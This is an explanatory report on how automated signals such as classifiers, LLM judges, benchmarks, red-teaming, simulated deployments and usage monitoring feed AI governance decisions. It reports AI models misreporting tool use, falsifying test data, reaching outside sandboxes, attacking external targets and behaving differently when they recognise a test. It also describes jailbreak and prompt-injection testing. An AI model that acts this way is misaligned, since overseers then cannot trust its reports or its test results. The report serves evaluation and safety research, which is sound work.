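# Automated Risk Signals in AI Governance: Sources, Reliability and Limits

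## What is an automated risk signal, and what decisions does it feed?

An automated risk signal is a measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people use to estimate the chance or size of harm. Software produces it without a person judging each case. Examples include scores on safety tests, counts of conversations that a filter has flagged, statistics on wrong predictions and counts of accidents. Companies, hospitals and public agencies that run AI systems use these estimates to decide whether to release a system, restrict it, investigate it or withdraw it.

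The people who make decisions about an AI system did not always build it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms in the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. The provider may have test results that the deployer never sees, while the deployer knows its own staff and customers far better.

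Signals come from four sources:

- Tests: the provider puts prompts or tasks to the system, mostly before release, and software grades the results.
- Monitoring of use: software scans live conversations, or the actions of an AI agent, for signs of trouble.
- Performance statistics: software tracks error rates and watches for drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs.
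- Incident reports: people file accounts of harm or near-harm, and software sorts and counts them.

### From a message to a decision

When someone tells Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, that they feel like cutting themselves, a classifier reads the message in parallel with the chatbot, without access to the chatbot's internal workings. A classifier is a model that sorts an input or output into categories, in this case "self-harm" and "not self-harm". *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) describes two stages. A fast model first converts the message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might be relevant. Its developers tuned it to miss as little as possible. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms.

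Classifiers generally produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a message is flagged. In the chatbot Ash, a confirmed flag brings up a banner with crisis lines and a direct route to human help. It also puts the chatbot under closer safety monitoring for up to five turns. The system makes this first decision within moments, without human involvement.

A classifier can raise a flag when no one has been harmed or is in danger. Anthropic runs a classifier on its chatbot Claude that flags fiction about suicide as well as messages from people who may be suicidal. This is sensible for deciding when to show a help banner, since a novelist loses little by seeing a phone number. But because the flags include fiction, counting them would be a poor measure of how many people are in crisis.

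A provider can calculate a rate by adding up what its software detects over a week and dividing by the number of users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The rate for messages was 0.05%, but it also counted implicit indicators, so the two rates differ in more than their denominators. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods matured. A rise from one quarter to the next could therefore come from a change in the users, the chatbot or the classifier, and the rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

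Someone then has to judge the risk from the rate and use that judgement to make a decision about the system as a whole. OpenAI, for example, changed its default model to respond better to people in distress. It then estimated that responses falling short of its own standard in suicide and self-harm conversations had become 65% less frequent, and took this as evidence that the change had worked. This decision rested on the same kind of detection as the banner, but it concerned every ChatGPT user rather than one conversation.

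### Risk as expected harm

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for software that estimates the risk of an AI system continuously, turn that idea into a formula for expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Here ω is one possible outcome of using the system, p(ω) is its probability, and L(ω) is its loss, the amount of harm expressed as a number. The sum runs over all possible outcomes.

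A rare failure can add as much to the total as a common one if its loss is large enough. Suppose one failure wastes an hour of a user's time, has a loss of 1 and occurs in one conversation out of 100. Another leads to a lasting injury, has a loss of 10,000 and occurs in one conversation out of a million. Each adds 0.01 to the total. A team that only counted failures would see 10,000 wasted hours for every injury, and would probably conclude that wasted time was the problem.

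No automated signal measures either term directly, so every signal is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what somebody wants to know. Banerjee and Raju say that their own design, CENTRY, does not observe the risk, the loss or the probabilities, and instead infers hidden risk levels from how the system and its surroundings interact. They add that risk does not belong to a model alone, because the same model can be riskier with other users or in another setting.

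Some proxies are closer to the harm than others. OpenAI's 0.15% figure estimates how often people show signs of suicidal intent while using ChatGPT. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how likely a reply is to make matters worse, or by how much. Stamatis and colleagues used a closer proxy by looking for conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources from either the banner or the chatbot. They found three in a sample of 20,000, all involving self-injury rather than suicide. This is still a proxy, since one of the three users wrote afterwards that the urge to cut had gone away, and showing someone a hotline number doesn't guarantee their safety.

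The classifier can also miss a real risk, because it assesses the wording of a message rather than what the person is about to do. One Ash user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close the urge was. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the message because nothing in it explicitly mentioned self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

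El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish risk assessment from evaluation, two tasks that organisations often conflate. Risk assessment sets out which harms could happen, how likely and severe they are, and what the organisation will accept. Evaluation tests whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. Automated signals are a form of evaluation. Without a risk assessment, an organisation can't judge whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable, because it hasn't decided how serious the failure is.

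### The basic error terms

Measuring how often a signal is wrong means comparing it with the ground truth, the label people agree to treat as correct, which usually comes from human experts. Stamatis and colleagues did this for an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade an AI system's output or, as here, to label whole conversations. They ran the judge four times on each conversation and flagged the conversation if at least three runs were positive. Clinicians who could not see the judge's results then labelled 600 randomly chosen conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

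| | Clinicians: present | Clinicians: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flag | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge: no flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the signal flags, here 6 of 6, or 100%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged: 589 of 594, or 99.2%. Precision asks how many of the flags are right, and the answer is 6 of 11, or 54.5%. The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, which in this sample is 6 of 600, or 1%. ("Harmful" is shorthand. The clinicians labelled what a conversation contained, not what came of it.)

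The perfect sensitivity rests on only six true cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%, so a judge that misses almost half of such conversations could still have produced this result. The specificity estimate is much more precise because it rests on 594 conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate as well as on the signal. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%, so almost all of its flags were correct. The researchers projected that the same filter's precision would fall to 71.6% if only 2% of messages were crises,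 because there would be far more harmless messages for each real crisis. They concluded that people would have to check its alerts.

Experts can disagree about the labels used to measure a signal's accuracy. In the wider Ash audit, two psychologists reviewed conversations mainly for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and they agreed on 97% of them. When OpenAI asked experts whether a chatbot's response was desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. It is easier to judge whether a topic came up than whether somebody handled it well. For the harder question, a signal's measured accuracy depends partly on which expert supplied the labels.

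### What organisations monitor

Self-harm is one concern among many. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied the monitoring of AI systems after release more broadly. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026, NIST AI 800-4), sorts monitoring into six categories.

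| Category | What it measures | A question that practitioners or researchers raise |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system's functions still work as intended | How can one detect that a model has gone stale? |
| Operational | The infrastructure and the level of service | How fast does the model do a task on given hardware, and how much downtime is there? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | How well do people and the AI perform together over time? |
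| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Is the model trying to subvert the monitoring? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does use stay within the acceptable-use policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Which outside effects can the system's operator monitor, and which escape? |

The centre's staff drafted the categories from 23 papers and compared the draft with groupings that three language models proposed from the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal experts, one for experts from universities, civil society and industry, and a large one where participants devised their own categories before seeing the draft. NIST reports over 250 participants in total, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers assigned each workshop statement to a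 category, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

Rao and colleagues found wide agreement among participants that monitoring is necessary, but little agreement on how to do it. Best practices, validated methods and a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants said it is often unclear what to measure. High-quality ground truth is scarce once a system is in use, because correct labels arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Organisations need thresholds for how far a measurement may deviate before someone reviews the system. Participants were also unsure what should happen after an anomaly is detected. How to balance automated monitoring with human checks remains an open question.

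This is evidence about the state of a profession rather than about any particular tool. The study did not measure any monitor's accuracy, recorded its workshops only in notes, and covers literature only up to June 2025. Its finding that no accepted standard existed is still hard to dismiss, since the monitoring specialists at the workshops would presumably have known of one.

### The decisions

The earliest decision these signals feed is whether to release a system. El Filali and Bedar tie evaluation results to deployment approval, wider use and the amount of autonomy an AI agent receives. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers set thresholds for "key risk indicators", the most important of which is the model's capability. Crossing a threshold triggers protective measures, and a second set of indicators tracks whether those measures keep the risk within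 the developer's chosen tolerance.

After a model is released, risk signals most commonly lead to restrictions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company automatically blocks responses that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training. The company acknowledged that its classifiers had missed some content, usually because they underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

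More serious cases go to a person. In the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), software flags cases for review, and people decide whether to alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has named in advance. When the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, with a target of under one hour. The contact receives a message only if the reviewers share the concern. The message is short and gives the general reason but no chat details.

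The threshold for review depends partly on how much staff time is available. For 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians every conversation that the classifier had missed and the judge had flagged in at least one of its four runs. The clinicians confirmed 45 of these 276 conversations. They could not keep up with the false alarms, so for the December batch, also of 10,000, the researchers required flags in three of the four runs. The clinicians then confirmed 35 of the 68 conversations they reviewed. The September results also gave the stricter rule some support, since among 318 conversations with only one or two positive runs, nobody had found an at-risk user who had not received crisis resources.

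When a measurement worsens after an update, the provider can roll back to the previous version. Providers can also report a case to an authority. In August 2025, OpenAI could refer a user to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The AI Act imposes legal duties to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

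The last resort is to withdraw or recall the system. Under the Act, withdrawal means stopping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

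## What can tests say about a system's behaviour in use?

Before a model's release, hardly anyone outside its provider has used it, so most of the provider's evidence about its behaviour comes from tests. Software grades the model's replies either by checking for a known answer or by using an LLM judge. Providers publish the results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies the model. How far the results apply to ordinary use depends on where the prompts came from and whether the model behaves the same way during tests.

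### The tests behind a release

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. El Filali and Bedar describe two common ways of scoring. With multiple-choice questions, software can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. This takes little computation and is repeatable, but it can favour models that suit the format. Free-form answers are closer to real use but harder to score, because many answers can be right. Even the spacing of a prompt can change the score. For people building a model, a sudden change in the score often matters more than its level, because a drop of 20 points after a change in the training data means that something has broken.

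Test results also depend on the scoring rule. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinical uses of AI, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). How much of a capability the public can use depends on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model, and only Fable, which is open to everybody, has the strong safeguards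 for cybersecurity and biology.

A test result therefore applies to one configuration of a system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that ran without the external biology classifiers. This variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

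In automated adversarial testing, or red-teaming, one model attacks another. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that attacker models wrote against its earlier models. It also runs attackers that read each answer and adapt over several turns. In these adaptive tests, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so the result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. It estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

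Finally, some tests use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" from real conversations of this kind and reports how often a new model replies safely. It runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

### Why failure rates on hard prompts do not transfer to use

OpenAI warns that the error rates on its challenging prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose users send many kinds of message, kind *i* makes up a share sᵢ of the traffic, and the model fails on it at a rate fᵢ. The failure rate in use is then:

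r = Σ sᵢ · fᵢ

A set of hard prompts replaces the shares sᵢ with shares that the test's designers picked. Suppose one message in 10,000 is of a hard kind on which the model fails 10% of the time, and the model fails on one in 100,000 of the rest. In 100,000 messages, it will fail on about one hard message and one ordinary one. The failure rate on the test is 10%, which is 5,000 times the rate in use. If an update then halves the failures on hard messages and triples them on ordinary ones, the test's failure rate falls to 5%, while failures in use rise from 2 to 3.5 per 100,000.

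OpenAI has published real figures for both rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set the challenging-prompt results for several GPT-5 models beside the rates that an LLM judge later found in ChatGPT. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in ChatGPT, per 100,000 |
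|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the test rates in the middle column into the rates in use in the right-hand column. The test rate is about 1,200 times the rate in use for graphic violence and about 60 times for sexual content. Ranking the categories by test score would put violence well above sexual content, although sexual content was eight times as common in use. A test score of 0.0% also didn't mean that the problem was absent.

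Test results can even move in the opposite direction from behaviour in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ChatGPT.

Hard prompts also bias comparisons between models in favour of the newest one. OpenAI says older models' lower scores on its fixed jailbreaks are to be expected, because attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. Nobody selected the prompts for breaking the new model. To limit this bias, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

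Estimating a rate in use from adversarial tests would also require knowing how many people attack the system, how skilled they are and how often they try again. The tests don't provide this information. They can, however, expose a weakness that ordinary traffic would take a long time to reveal, which is a good reason to keep running them.

### Simulating a deployment

Test prompts can differ from real ones, and an obvious remedy is to test with real prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for this in July 2026. They applied it to GPT-5.4 as follows.

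1. Sample: software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate: GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. Audit: an automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Predict: an LLM judge with fixed instructions labels every reply for each known category. The share it flags is the forecast.
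5. Check: after the release, the same judge labels real replies from GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, from hate and self-harm to lying about tool use. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excluded business customers, programming agents and chats with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to that part of the traffic.

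The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Simulation looks better at this than challenging prompts, but the number of cases is small. In the 13 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation by Williams and colleagues got the direction right in 12 (92%), against 7 (54%) for the prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate changed little, simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

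Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some categories are always far more common than others and any method that reflects this will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for repeating the rates of GPT-5.2.

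In 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than a forecast that repeated the previous rate, but its average score was no better. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A provider can't use this pattern to decide when to rely on the simulation, because the provider learns which rates changed a lot only after the release.

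Two categories show how widely the forecasts varied in accuracy. GPT-5.2 misreported its use of tools in 65.0 replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted a rise to 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 206.8. The forecast was much worse for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but the judge found 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

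The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users asked contributed much less. The researchers had generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

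The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they did not clearly beat predictions based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The final comparison favours simulation (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections made after the outcomes were known, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmation.

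Even a forecast that matches the measured outcome perfectly can be wrong, because the same LLM judge labels the simulated replies and the real ones. If the judge misses half of all harassment, it will miss about half in both places, and the forecast and the measured outcome will agree while both are about half the true rate. Agreement shows that the simulated replies resemble the real ones as labelled by this judge. Only a comparison with human labels can show whether those labels are correct. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but the researchers note that the labels may still be imperfect.

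The audit is meant to catch problems that have no category yet. Applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A sample of a million conversations will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. The judge flagged 34 replies for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use inside the company, not as a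 direct measure of safety outside it.

Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's logs. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, and an outside auditor could make such forecasts without the provider's permission.

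### When a model recognises the test

Real conversation openings also have the advantage of looking real. System cards now routinely discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its provider learns little from that test about how the model will behave with users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each had come from. A transcript's score is the share of answers that identify it as a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models'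 AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Measurements of whether a model can tell it is being tested have biases. Questions that work well on one model can do no better than chance on another. All the models judged conversations written by Claude more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a model's measured awareness depends on which model wrote the transcripts. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. Asking the question also raises the idea of a test, so Li and colleagues regard the result as an upper limit. A model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted.

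Another approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quotes the company as saying that its next model showed still more signs of awareness.

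A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activations of six open-weight models. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Prompts with more test-like activations were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the result is a reason not to take the absence of such remarks as proof that a model hasn't detected a test.

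Anthropic combines transcripts with internal evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

Williams and colleagues compared traditional tests, simulated deployments and real traffic directly, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

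| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were from people trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork.

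This advantage may not last. In the later simulation with programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the comparison is rough because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. It gives more weight to a check in which a model tried to tell real trajectories from simulated ones. The model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% that perfect realism would give.

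There is stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that this awareness changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic reported that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a newer model. In this small experiment, peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls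 it very tentative.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and its reasoning often suggested that the environment might be fake. The institute noted that the result is much weaker evidence about real situations if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But models from other companies had wrongly called their surroundings simulated before attacking real systems.

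The effect on a test result can be written down. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *v* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The test then measures:

m = a · v + (1 − a) · u

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, a test it recognises 50% of the time will find half the true rate of misbehaviour, and one it recognises 99% of the time will find a hundredth. If the model misbehaves more when it recognises a test, because it thinks nothing is at stake, the test overstates the true rate. Providers have begun to publish figures related to how often their models recognise tests. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, which leaves readers unable to correct the test results in either direction.

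Good test results have become weaker evidence because models can suspect that they are being tested. In one Apollo test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. Heidari and colleagues report that another outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a leading model. Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. According to Help Net Security, it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The improvement may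 well be real, but the test alone can't establish how much of it will carry over to real use.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. El Filali and Bedar say that tests used to take years to saturate and now take months. They cite advice from Ofir Press, a benchmark designer, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. If they already score 80%, the test has no useful life left.

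OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains several examples of tests at or near saturation. The company introduced its challenging prompts because models were scoring close to the maximum on the standard ones. It has dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions for the same reason, and the score on its test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions is now 99.99%. HealthBench is little more than a year old, but the differences between leading models' scores on it are already close to being mostly noise.

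Replacing a test means that scores from different years are no longer comparable, as OpenAI warns about its own system cards. Designers also tend to find harder prompts by collecting recent failures, which makes the test less like ordinary use. A saturated test can still show if a later version gets worse, but it can't show whether a strong model has become dangerous.

A provider may have to rely on expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are an example. At the level it calls CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. No benchmark directly measures whether a model could replace such an expert. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said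 this was much less clear than for previous models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards of an earlier Fable model for the public version.

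## What does monitoring of real use reveal?

Once a model is in public use, its provider can see what people ask it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). No staff could read everything these users write, and many of them would object if anyone tried. Providers therefore rely mostly on software, which sorts individual messages, compares accounts, summarises large numbers of conversations, counts users' ratings and searches the logs of AI agents.

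### Messages and accounts

Classifiers make mistakes in live use that their developers did not foresee, and finding them requires a second signal. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's safety classifiers by having Claude score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's average score with the share the classifiers had flagged.

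The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans the tracking of individuals. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user wanted it translated, and they flagged only 31% of a group of unconstrained role-plays on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as the ground truth, so the method can't find mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

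Some abuse doesn't show in any single conversation. Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff reviewed the conversations before acting rather than banning accounts automatically, since an innocent user can end up in a suspicious group.

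Investigations of this kind find individual cases of misuse but don't measure how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The number of cases depends on how hard the investigators looked as well as on how much misuse there was, and nobody knows how many operations they missed.

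An account's history can also help to separate a pattern from a stray remark, but a new account has none. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT with more than a dozen accounts. Parents often received alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders late or not at all, and the alerts that did arrive concerned accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account and that much of the testing may have ended by then. Common Sense Media replies that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough.

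### Summaries of many conversations

A classifier finds only what somebody has told it to look for. Anthropic built Clio, the system that produced the topic groups above, to find problems that nobody has listed. It works in four steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones together.
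3. A language model writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. Software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes to thousands of narrow ones, and analysts browse it.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones, and the researchers warn that the model can misinterpret slang or sarcasm and that a broad category title can hide an important subtopic. They treat the results as leads to follow up.

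Anthropic used Clio in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. A team that had prepared only for elaborate disinformation could have missed most of this activity.

Later work counted conversations as well as summarising them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It estimated how often a conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The larger model rated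 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user.

The checks on these ratings do not rule out errors. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard is lenient on a four-level scale because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, so at least one in ten never reached the larger model.

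The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

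### Users' ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the easiest signal to collect, but for some harms, riskier conversations get better ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. People like to hear that they are right, so a provider that monitored only satisfaction would miss the problem, and one that trained its model on those ratings could make it worse.

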